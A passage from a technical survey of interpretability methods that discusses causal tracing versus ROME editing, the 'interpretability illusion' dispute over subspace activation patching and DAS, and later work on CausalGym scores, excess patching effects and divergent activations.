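Meng and colleagues found that tracing and editing results agreed when averaged across facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether they also agree for individual facts. They used 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J recalls correctly, and compared each fact's causal tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer.

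Editing success was nearly unrelated to where tracing located a fact, although edits should work best in those layers if they overwrite a stored fact. The correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing located many facts outside the usual editing range, but edits at layer 6 still achieved on average 99% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability, and edits at every other layer tested except the last achieved more than 96%.

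The correlation could have been low because inserting a false fact is a different task from recovering a true one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried erasing the true fact, strengthening it, and making the model recall it from a prompt with a noised subject, as in causal tracing. They also tried other editing methods. The tracing results explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance. The relationship was strongest with the noised subject, the variant most similar to tracing.

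Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in other layers. This surprised them because later layers depend on the right information from earlier ones. They left explaining the mechanism to future work.

The results of Makelov and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism. To insert a false fact, an edit needs a layer whose neuron activations distinguish the subject from other subjects and whose output can carry a signal that later components turn into the new answer. An MLP layer can meet both requirements without storing the original fact, because its input already contains information about the subject and its output matrix can write along any direction of the residual stream. A rank-one edit connects the subject's activations to the new signal, creating a pathway that can outweigh the original answer, whichever layers that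 answer comes from.

Creating a new pathway is acceptable in editing, since the purpose is to change the model, but a successful edit does not show that the layer previously stored the fact. Hase and colleagues similarly distinguish causal tracing, which shows which activations carry information about a fact, from editing, which shows where a change in the weights can alter the answer. They do not reject the tracing results, which helped to identify the last token of the subject as a good place to edit.

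This explanation fits the findings in GPT-J, but Makelov and colleagues tested it in GPT-2 XL and did not check whether it predicts which individual edits succeed. The layers where their intervention closely matched ROME do not include layer 18, and Meng and colleagues' edits generalised best around that layer. Makelov and colleagues compared the interventions by the probability of the false answer and the disturbance to the layer's output, not by whether related facts changed as they should. The exact result, that every one-dimensional patch has a matching edit, does not depend on the layer or model.

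Researchers can use ROME without deciding where a fact is stored. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies model editing to moral judgments, runs ROME on GPT-2 XL at an editing library's default layer, without causal tracing.

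## The dispute over whether the effect is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues used the word "illusion" because a researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that MLP layer 8 carries the position signal. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but object to calling the effect an illusion. They see mixed directions as an ordinary part of how networks represent information, and think interpretability methods should be able to find them.

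The two groups overlap. Atticus Geiger, the first author of the paper that introduced DAS, co-wrote both the reply and Makelov and colleagues' 2024 conference paper, which still has "interpretability illusion" in its title. The reply answers the original 2023 version, whose three authors thanked Geiger for pushing back on its framing and later commented on a draft of the reply.

The two groups also agree on most of the experimental results. Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the position signal in GPT-2 Small and got an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8, but only 4% in the neurons of MLP layer 8. Both conclude that this MLP layer plays little or no part in the task.

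### Whether a genuine direction passes the test

To check for a dormant pathway, Makelov and colleagues split a learned direction v into a readable part r and a disconnected part n, and patched the readable part alone. Wu and colleagues wrote out how this changes the output of an MLP layer. If Δ is the source activation minus the base activation and W is the layer's output matrix, then

change from patching v = (Δ·n + Δ·r) Wr

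change from patching r alone = (Δ·r) Wr

The two differ by (Δ·n) Wr. Wu and colleagues define the illusion as the effect of this extra term, and argue that genuine directions will also produce this effect. When a feature of the input changes, activations usually change along disconnected directions as well as readable ones, so a direction that follows the feature will usually have a disconnected part.

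Their example is the three-unit network, where both groups regard h₃ as the genuine carrier of the input. The output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the only readable direction is (0, 2, 1), and the readable part of h₃'s direction (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching h₃ gives an output of 5. Patching along (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives 1.8, which moves the output only 20% of the way from 1 to 5. By this measure, h₃ would count as an illusion.

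The 80% loss comes from using a vector that is too short. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1. A shorter vector multiplies the patch by the square of its length, which is 0.2 for (0, 0.4, 0.2). Makelov and colleagues describe their test as patching the subspace that the readable part spans, which means rescaling the vector to length 1 first. The output is then 5, so h₃ passes. In a footnote, Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss.

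The same calculation for the mixed direction reveals a different problem with the test:

| Direction | Output when patched | Readable part, not rescaled | Readable part, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Neither version of the test singles out the mixed direction. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps more of its effect than h₃ does. This happens because the three-unit network has a single output, so it has only one readable direction, and that direction varies with the input. GPT-2 Small's MLP layers have 768 readable dimensions, so the readable part of a learned direction may hardly vary across the prompts. The three-unit network shows how the effect arises but is too small to show whether the test works.

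In a real MLP layer, a direction fails the rescaled test if most of its effect comes from variation along its disconnected part, not merely because it has such a part. Wu and colleagues are right that this variation is common, but that does not explain why the MLP direction lost most of its effect without it, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect.

The example also raises the question of what makes h₃ genuine, since rotating the network's axes makes it swap roles with the mixed direction. Makelov and colleagues answer that in transformers the boundaries between components are meaningful, and such a rotation would have to cross them. They point out that tasks that manipulate text in the prompt, such as IOI, rely mostly on attention heads, whereas researchers have found MLP layers involved in recalling facts and common word pairs. An explanation that mixed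 the two would be more complicated and less principled. This is a reason to prefer an explanation that keeps them separate, but it does not prove that the mixed one is false.

### Accuracy and logit difference as evidence

Patching the MLP direction cut the logit difference by 46.7% but reversed only 4.2% of the answers. Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that GPT-2 Small answers 91.6% of the prompts correctly, and that in their own work on Alpaca, a larger language model, they reached accuracies of around 85% on a reasoning task, even with unfamiliar inputs. By their standard, researchers should not have taken the MLP direction for the position signal.

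They also argue that the percentage fall in logit difference can exaggerate a trivial change. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the wrong name taking the rest, the logit difference falls by about 50%, although the model's behaviour is almost the same. However, the prompts in this experiment have an average logit difference of about 3.3, which corresponds to odds of 27 to 1 for the right name. A fall of 46.7% would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1.

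Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single component need not reverse an answer when several components contribute to it. The strongest evidence for this comes from Wu and colleagues' reply. They applied DAS to each attention head in layer 8 separately, and accuracy was about 0% for every head, including heads 6 and 10, two of the four S-Inhibition heads that write the position signal. Accuracy stayed below 20% for these two heads together but reached about 48% for the layer's combined attention output. They conclude that the signal is distributed across heads.

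Low accuracy, such as 4%, is weak evidence that a single component lacks relevant structure, because by that measure the S-Inhibition heads would have even less of it than MLP layer 8. Accuracy is more informative in the residual stream at the last position, since the whole signal has to pass through there to reach the Name Movers.

High accuracy cannot rule out a dormant pathway either, since the mixed direction in the three-unit network has perfect accuracy. Neither measure identifies which pathway a patch acts through. Wu and colleagues say that accuracy has limitations and welcome other measures, including ones based on logits.

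### Directions fitted to one pair of facts

The factual-recall directions in GPT-2 XL often changed the model's answer, but Wu and colleagues object that Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Like any method with many learned parameters, DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples. With one pair, it only has to find a direction that makes the model return the source prompt's answer, and Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions could do this. The matching high-level algorithm is "return the source answer", which does not describe how the model recalls facts.

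This criticism is correct, and the algebra strengthens it. For a single pair, one can choose a disconnected direction along which the two activations differ and combine it with a readable direction that writes the desired answer. Patching can then succeed even if the layer stores neither fact. However, ROME also inserts one fact at a time, so directions fitted to single facts are still relevant to why edits work.

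The criticism does not apply to the IOI experiment, which tested the directions on new prompts. Makelov and colleagues also tested for overfitting by training DAS on prompts with only two names and one template. In both the MLP layers and the residual stream, the learned directions worked significantly better on the training prompts than on varied ones. They had a small effect in layers where a direction trained on varied prompts had none.

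In the 2024 conference version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues say that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset, which narrows their disagreement with Wu and colleagues. But Wu and colleagues emphasise testing on new examples, whereas Makelov and colleagues also want researchers to check which components write to a direction and which read it. The IOI result shows why testing on new examples is not enough, since the MLP direction still cut the logit difference by almost half on them.

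### A new pathway or two that cancel

The algebra allows another interpretation of the MLP result, in which the layer contains two subspaces that both carry the position signal but normally cancel each other's effect on the output. The patch would change one and leave the other at its base value, so they would stop cancelling. Makelov and colleagues discuss this possibility themselves, and Wu and colleagues develop it for the three-unit network.

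In that network, one can describe h₁ and h₂ by their sum and difference instead of treating them separately. For an input x, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then contributes x to the output, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 contributes −x, and h₃ contributes x:

output = x − x + x

For a source input x′, patching the first direction gives x′ − x + x = x′. Patching h₃ gives x − x + x′, which is also x′. Patching the first two directions together gives x′ − x′ + x = x, so the output stays at its base value. On this description, the network copies its input in two ways and then subtracts one copy.

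Wu and colleagues see this as a case where several high-level explanations fit the same network. They point out that causal abstraction, the framework behind DAS, can distinguish explanations only by the interventions that researchers perform. Matching more of the hidden units could distinguish some of these explanations, but Wu and colleagues expect complex models to have several correct explanations.

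Component boundaries do not settle this question. Exchanging the roles of h₃ and the mixed direction would mix different components of a transformer, but two cancelling subspaces could both lie inside one MLP layer. Patching the whole layer cannot settle it either, because the patch would have no effect under either interpretation. Makelov and colleagues also concede that component-level explanations do not automatically take precedence over subspace-level ones.

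Some cancellation occurs in language models, for example through copy-suppression heads, which makes the cancelling interpretation less strange. The parallel is not close, however, because researchers can observe a copy-suppression head writing its own output on ordinary prompts. If a direction is perfectly dormant, the supposed pair of subspaces cancels on every prompt, so no ordinary run could show a separate effect from either.

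Makelov and colleagues give three reasons to favor the interpretation that the patch creates a pathway. First, strong features that almost exactly cancel each other seem unlikely to be common. Second, their general argument predicts effective directions in every MLP layer between two components that communicate, and it would be surprising if all these layers took part in a task when known circuits use so few components. Third, DAS found an effective direction in an MLP layer with random weights.

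The experiment with random weights is the most persuasive. Training had not given that layer any function, so a pair of cancelling subspaces found there could not be something the model had learned. One can still describe the random layer as containing such a pair, because the two descriptions are algebraically equivalent. But that description fits almost any MLP layer in the right place, so we learn little about this particular layer from it.

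Wu and colleagues also question some of the evidence that the readable part is dormant. Makelov and colleagues showed that activations for the two name orders separate more clearly along the disconnected part than along the readable part. Wu and colleagues reply that correlations cannot support strong causal claims, citing a study in which neurons that correlated strongly with a concept had little effect on tasks that used it. The warning is fair, but Makelov and colleagues also intervened by patching the parts separately, and they describe the disconnected part as a direction that correlates with a feature without affecting the output.

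Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the result should explain. Wu and colleagues say that well-supported examples of the effect would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure, meaning what the network can do when someone changes its internal state. Knowing this structure helps predict the effects of edits. But the evidence is against the claim that GPT-2 Small uses the MLP direction to complete ordinary sentences, and "illusion" is a reasonable name for that mistake. Backup heads raise a similar question, but they respond to an ablation, whereas the mixed direction has an effect only when a patch puts the layer in a state no prompt produces.

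### Matching any algorithm to any network

The rotation that DAS learns is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that some invertible map perfectly matches any algorithm for a task to any neural network, given five assumptions:

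- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task when it runs normally.

The match covers interventions that use values from runs on real inputs, as activation patching does. Roughly, the theorem holds because a sufficiently flexible map can contain the algorithm itself. After a swap, the transformed activation can still identify both the base and source inputs, so the map back to the network's neurons can output an activation that produces the algorithm's answer. Perfect interchange intervention accuracy would then be no evidence of how the network solves the task.

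Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions realistic. They prove that the second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random initial weights if one ignores rounding. They acknowledge that the third can fail in theory, since some networks cannot produce every output. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

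They therefore trained non-linear maps, using reversible neural networks in place of rotations. Geiger and colleagues had tested DAS on a task that involved comparing two pairs of objects. On this task, linear maps became much less accurate in the third layer of a small trained network, which suggested that the intermediate results were easier to find in earlier layers. Non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer for the same algorithms, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. In an untrained network, the most complex map was still more than 80% accurate.

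For an algorithm that copies the first object and computes the answer from it, however, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists for this algorithm too, and Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

They also tested the IOI task in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order the second time or in reverse. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy even in models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance on the task.

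The theorem does not cover these results, because untrained models do not solve the task and so violate its fifth assumption. But the maps failed on test prompts with names absent from training, which suggests that they had learned how to handle particular names rather than a general representation of name order.

Wu and colleagues take the theorem to mean that high interchange intervention accuracy supports an explanation only together with an assumption about how networks encode information. Ordinary DAS allows only linear maps, so the theorem does not show that its results are uninformative. The failure on new names also supports Wu and colleagues' demand for separate test examples.

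The theorem strengthens Makelov and colleagues' warning that a method can create the variable it appears to find, but it describes a different failure. A mixed direction is linear, so restricting DAS to linear maps does not exclude it. The MLP direction in GPT-2 Small also still worked on new names. Both groups therefore need evidence beyond a successful intervention. Sutter and colleagues consider linear maps sensible if there is reason to think the features are linear. Otherwise, they know of no principled way to trade off complexity against accuracy.

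### How later work treats the dispute

Researchers still treat dormant pathways as a practical risk. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its subspace patching partly by noting that it patches the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. Its method also looks for subspaces that vary nearly independently, rather than those with the largest effect. The two cancelling directions in the three-unit network would not qualify, because the value along one always determines the value along the other.

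Tanyel and Ayvaz describe a distinction from recent work that helps separate the two groups' concerns. When an intervention produces an unnatural activation, the change is harmless if it lies only along directions that do not affect behaviour, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. Wu and colleagues are right that variation along directions that do not affect behaviour is not itself a problem. Makelov and colleagues are concerned with patches that turn this variation into movement along a direction that does affect behaviour. Tanyel and Ayvaz add that checking the size of the change may not reveal this, because patching one direction never moves an activation further than patching the whole state.

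*Parasite Features* (November 2026) cites both sides and acknowledges that using disconnected directions may not be a problem for causal abstraction. It still uses the word "illusion" for a related effect, in which interventions manipulate spurious pathways and appear to reveal a causal relationship that does not exist in the model.

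## Learned subspaces that change the output more than the whole state does

In GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues changed the output more by patching their learned direction in the residual stream than by patching the whole stream, even though the whole stream contains that direction. Benchmarks that rank methods by the size of their effects show the same pattern on a larger scale.

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of finding a direction that controls a grammatical feature, using 29 tasks and Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one task, the correct next word is "is" after the base prompt "The author near the senators" and "are" after the source prompt "The authors near the senators". A method's score is how far patching along its direction moves the log odds from the base answer towards the source answer. The benchmark takes the score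 at the best position in each layer and averages over the layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, DAS scored 10.74, while a linear probe, which is a classifier trained to predict the feature from the activations, scored 3.66.

CausalGym also scores whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published DAS scores by the whole-state scores and found a median ratio between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size. If the scores measured what the network computes at a position, a single direction would contribute two to three times as much as the state that contains it.

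Arora and colleagues themselves questioned DAS's lead. They added control tasks with arbitrary answers, such as "dog" and "give" instead of "he" and "she", and DAS could often make the model produce these too. After they subtracted the control scores, DAS scored 3.34 in the 1-billion-parameter model and the probe scored 4.24. They suggested that DAS owes much of its advantage to seeing the model's outputs during training. But a control task only adjusts the score for a whole task and does not show how much of an effect at one site the network would produce by itself.

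### How the effects of the parts add up

Tanyel and Ayvaz use whole-state patching as the reference because it involves no training. Their theory explains when patching part of the state can change the output more than patching all of it. For one pair of prompts, let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation at a site. Let z be the log odds of the source answer over the base answer, and let w be the gradient of z at the midpoint between the two activations. If we treat the rest of the network as linear between these activations, whole-state patching changes z by approximately w·Δ.

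Patching along a direction d of length 1 adds only the part of Δ that lies along d, so

effect of d = (w·d)(d·Δ)

Splitting the activation into perpendicular directions gives separate patches that add up to Δ, with effects that add up to w·Δ. Patching one direction therefore changes the output more than patching the whole activation exactly when the patches along the remaining directions together push the output back towards the base answer. This is true however the researcher chose the direction.

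For a set of prompt pairs, the same information fits in one matrix:

M = the symmetric part of the average of wΔᵀ

The average effect of patching along d is dᵀMd. The average effect of patching the whole state is the trace of M, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. The largest average effect of patching along any single direction is the top eigenvalue, λ₁, reached by patching along its eigenvector. For a k-dimensional subspace, the maximum is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues. The network and the prompts determine all of these values, so researchers can compute them before training anything.

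For a single pair, λ₁ = ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|). This is larger than w·Δ unless w and Δ point the same way, so for almost any pair, patching along some direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the two prompts differ only along the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), while the output responds equally to both coordinates, so w = (1, 1). Then M has rows (1, ½) and (½, 0). Its trace is 1 and its eigenvalues are 1.207 and −0.207.

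| What is patched | Movement of the activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| the whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| the top eigenvector, (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| the direction perpendicular to it | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The top eigenvector lies halfway between Δ and w. Patching it moves the activation by 0.354 along the second coordinate, although the prompts don't differ there. Patching the perpendicular direction causes the opposite movement, so the two cancel when the whole state is patched. Patching the variable's own direction, (1, 0), has an effect of exactly 1, so a larger effect doesn't mean that a direction isolates the variable better.

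If the output instead responds only to the second coordinate, so w = (0, 1), whole-state patching has no effect, because the prompts differ only in the first. But patching along (1, 1)/√2 moves the activation by (½, ½) and changes the output by ½. Makelov and colleagues described this dormant-pathway effect. Here, the first coordinate is causally disconnected and the second is dormant.

The same geometry therefore covers both a moderate excess and an effect produced entirely by the patch. If all pairs share one gradient direction, the ratio of the largest effect to the whole-state effect depends only on the angle θ between that direction and the average change of the activation:

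λ₁ / trace = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1.207 at 45 degrees and grows without limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees.

An excess is neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem Makelov and colleagues described. In their three-unit network, patching the mixed direction changed the output from 1 to 5, exactly as patching the whole layer did, so comparing the two effects would not reveal the dormant unit. (Patching the top eigenvector in that network would raise the output to about 9.3.) Conversely, patching their residual-stream direction in GPT-2 Small had a larger effect than patching the whole state, but good independent evidence indicates that this direction carries the position signal.

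When the gradients differ between pairs, there may be no single direction that changes the output as much on average as the whole state does. Suppose one pair has w = Δ = (1, 0) and another has w = Δ = (0, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1 on each pair, but patching any one direction has an average effect of ½.

### The influence of the training objective

M determines which effects are possible at a site, and the training objective determines which of them a method finds. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which falls as the source answer becomes more probable, so the loss can keep falling as the effect grows, even after the patch has matched the source run. A squared error between the patch's effect and the total effect is lowest when the two are equal. Probes and differences between class means are computed without using the patch's effect.

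Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these objectives on 90 tasks, including grammar, sentiment, factual recall and IOI, in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the final layer's output at the last position. This site is a complete cut, so patching the whole state there produces exactly the total effect. In 1,124 of the 1,168 combinations of task and model, a direct search found a single direction whose effect exceeded the total effect on test prompts. DAS trained with cross-entropy also exceeded it in 1,096 of those cases. The median effect of DAS was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model.

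Training DAS with the squared error from the same starting directions gave results a median of 3.0% away from the total effect. This closeness is expected, because the squared error trains DAS to match the total effect. The model, prompts and starting directions were the same in both cases, so the objective must account for most of the difference.

On tasks where every pair has the same two answers, the theory also predicted the largest possible effect from the angle θ, measured on the training prompts. The median error for each model was between 2.1% and 5.6%. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a ratio of 3.3. Tanyel and Ayvaz excluded Gemma-2-9B from these figures after seeing its results. That model limits the size of its logits and fits the first-order theory less well.

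In 27 of the 28 cases where DAS trained with cross-entropy did not exceed the total effect, the base answer was "ever", to which the models gave a median probability of 0.6% or less. Making "ever" less likely raises the log odds considerably but hardly changes the probability of the source answer. It therefore barely reduces the cross-entropy loss, so DAS did not learn to do it.

The excess remains when directions are tested on new examples, as Wu and colleagues recommend, because a direction can overshoot in the same way on every prompt. DAS exceeded the total effect on new IOI templates in all 13 models tested, and on new prompts about facts in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could. The excess often disappeared when the test used a different grammatical construction or sentiment template, but in those tests even the best direction often did not exceed the total effect.

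Adding dimensions does not solve the problem either. On IOI with twenty possible names, no single direction exceeded the total effect in any model, as in the example with two perpendicular gradients, but DAS with 16 or more dimensions exceeded it in every model.

### Matching the source run's distribution

Bao and colleagues (2026) proposed CDAS, a version of DAS with a different training objective. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Bao's group was concerned with steering, the use of interventions to control a model's behaviour. They argued that objectives that maximise a token's probability make steering prone to overfitting. CDAS keeps the same subspace patch but trains it to reproduce the source run's probabilities for all possible next tokens. It measures the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence.

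At the final layer's output, CDAS removed most of the excess. Its median effect was 0.91 to 1.06 times the total effect, depending on the model, although individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95. CDAS can miss the total effect because it matches the whole distribution, and one direction may not be able to reproduce every pair's distribution at once.

In earlier layers, a single position usually carries only part of the difference between the prompts. A direction that makes the model reproduce the source run from that position must change the output more than patching the position's whole activation does. Matching the source run is therefore the wrong target for measuring what the position contributes.

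### Excess effects inside the network

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS at every second layer and every region of the sentence in six models with up to 1 billion parameters. Cross-entropy DAS changed the output significantly more than whole-state patching did at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the difference between the prompts could reach. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 times the total effect.

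One of their examples pairs the movie review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" with a negative version. In layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole activation at "cherished" moves the answer by 0.09 times the total effect. Patching the learned direction there moves it by 0.86 times the total effect.

The extra effect at this site comes mostly through attention weights. A head's attention to a position depends on a score, which changes with the activation at that position. If a is the gradient of the score with respect to that activation, whole-state patching changes the score by a·Δ, while the best single direction changes it by ½(a·Δ + |a||Δ|). This is the formula for λ₁ with a in place of w. A direction can therefore make a head attend to the position even if the difference between the prompts has no effect on the score (a·Δ = 0), provided the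 direction changes the score enough. Raising an attention weight from 1% to 50%, for example, requires the score to increase by about 4.6.

To measure how much these effects depended on changes in attention, the researchers froze all later attention weights at their values from the base run. At "cherished", this removed 89% of the learned direction's effect. Across all sites, it removed 58% of the total amount by which the learned directions' effects exceeded those of whole-state patching, but only 10% of the total effect of whole-state patching itself. The learned directions therefore relied on changes in attention much more than whole-state patching did.

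Changing the objective helped here too, if the target was right. Training with squared error against the total effect still produced a median excess of 0.09 times the total effect across all sites, compared with 0.11 for cross-entropy. Training with squared error against the effect of whole-state patching at each site brought the learned effects close to that target.

Results from directions chosen without any training confirm that the geometry matters more than the training procedure. Outside the IOI tasks, patching the difference between class means had 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, patching the average gradient had 0.93 times, and patching the direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times.

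The first-order theory predicts the excess only roughly in these layers. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the excess that DAS reached. At 4,894 sites, DAS also exceeded the theory's maximum for one direction, mostly through attention.

### The route test

Tanyel and Ayvaz turn the comparison into a test for any learned direction at any site:

1. Measure e, the effect of patching along the direction, on test pairs.
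2. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the site alone. Then patch the site together with one other region of the same layer and subtract the effect of patching the other region alone. Repeat this for each region, choose the version with the largest effect on the training pairs, and measure it on the test pairs. Call the result G*.
3. Measure e again with all later attention weights frozen at their base values.
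4. Compute confidence intervals by resampling the test pairs.
5. If G* is reliably above zero, report e/G*. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the learned direction and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
6. If G* is not reliably above zero but both e and e − G* are, call the site off-route. The direction changes the answer there, but whole-state patching has no detectable positive effect.
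7. In any other case, conclude that there is no evidence that the network uses the site.

The second step guards against AND structures between positions, but it made little difference in these experiments. Where a second region gave a larger effect, the median gain was 0.002 times the total effect.

The table shows the test's results for the movie review and for a second sentence, "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very". It gives each effect as a multiple of the total effect.

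| Site in Qwen2.5-0.5B | e | G* | Share of e removed by freezing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 3% | below the whole state |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 89% | 8.5 times the whole state |
| final layer, last position | 2.98 | 1 | 0% | about 3 times the whole state |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 88% | off-route |
| "very", layer 12 (second sentence) | 0.49 | about 0 | 12% | off-route |

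Across all six models, cross-entropy DAS was off-route at 4,300 sites. Most of the effects at these sites were small, with a median of 0.04 times the total effect, and freezing attention removed 75% of their sum. CDAS, which matches the source run's distribution, was off-route at only slightly fewer sites (3,720).

An off-route effect looks like the dormant-pathway effect, but the test does not settle the dispute between Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, because whole-state patching produces no effect under either interpretation. The test shows how little of the effect the network passes on in ordinary runs, which both sides can accept.

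The reference can also be too low. It comes from patching only the last token of each region, with at most one other region added, so it misses effects that require three regions to change together. The measurements inside the network cover single directions, mostly in small models, although three tasks in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave similar results. None of the models was instruction-tuned. DAS was the only method tested that seeks a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only patches that copy values from another run, so their numbers do not apply to steering, ablation or model editing.

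### CausalGym's scores reconsidered

Across all tasks and model sizes in CausalGym, DAS scored above whole-state patching in 251 of 261 published entries, while the other six methods together did so in 112 of 1,740. This fits the theory, since only DAS has an objective that rewards a larger effect.

Part of the difference between the methods also came from an error in CausalGym's code. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the code swapped the token positions of the base and source sentences, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. They corrected this and reran five of the smaller Pythia models on the affected tasks. The difference between class means then scored 0.96–0.98 times as high as whole-state patching, up from 0.58–0.78, and the probes scored 0.96–1.00 times as high. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high. The simple methods had therefore captured nearly all of the effect the network produced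 along these features, and DAS had produced a larger effect than the network did.

DAS's lead over whole-state patching came from scoring higher at the same positions in the sentence, not from finding better ones. The researchers rebuilt the benchmark's measurements at every layer of six models. Whole-state patching had about the same effect at the positions where DAS scored best as it did at its own best positions.

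Much of what Arora and colleagues concluded about the models still holds. In one task, "No farmer that contacted no guard has caught" should be followed by "any", while the same sentence beginning with "The" should be followed by "some". They inferred that the information moves from the first word to "that", then to "has", and finally to the verb. Whole-state patching in Pythia-1B confirmed this path. But in layers 6 to 8, DAS also found effects at the first word of 1.1 to 1.4 times the total effect, while whole-state patching found at most 0.06. Freezing attention removed at least 97% of these DAS effects. A researcher relying on DAS alone would conclude that the first word still mattered in layers where the network had almost stopped using it.

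Tigges and colleagues (2024) reported that patching a sentiment direction at every position of a layer in Pythia-1.4B recovered 109.8% of the logit difference, where patching the whole state gives exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated this with three starting points and got 114.7%, with a confidence interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. Because that interval includes 100%, the published excess may be noise.

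When whole-state patching produces the source answer on every test pair, a benchmark that counts correct answers can't show that patching a learned direction changes the output more, because the score is already at its maximum.

### Activations outside the natural distribution

A patch can produce an effect of the right size by putting the model in an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that interventions often produce activations unlike any that occur in ordinary runs. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. The paper proved that patching single coordinates eventually does this for every shape except a box aligned with the axes. In language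 models, it measured the same divergence for DAS, for patches along a difference of means, and for reconstructions by sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of learned features.

They introduced the distinction between harmless divergence and the pernicious kind, which activates a hidden pathway. One of their pernicious cases is a network with four inputs, a, b, c and d, and three hidden units that output zero whenever their input is negative:

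h₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)

h₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d)

A positive sum means class A, and a sum of zero means class B. The patch adds the difference between the two class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B activation.

| Activation (a, b, c, d) | Hidden units | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
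| class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| first class B example, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| second class B example, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A. The second does so through h₁, which also responds to a real class A example. The first works only through h₃, which is zero on all four natural activations. Nobody trained this direction to change the output, so hidden pathways can still occur when the training objective doesn't reward changing the output.

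A patch can also appear harmless until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extended this network with a context value and a third class, C. With the patched activation, the output switched from class A to class C when the context value passed 0.75. Without the patch, the value would have to reach 1 to produce class C. Testing more contexts helps detect such changes, but it is impossible to test every context.

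They stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. Activating a hidden pathway undermines a claim about how the network normally works, but may not matter if the claim is only that a subspace can control the output. They offer no general test for harmful divergence, but partly address it with a loss that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small amount of this loss to DAS brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. They acknowledge that patched activations can still activate hidden pathways even when they are closer to natural ones.

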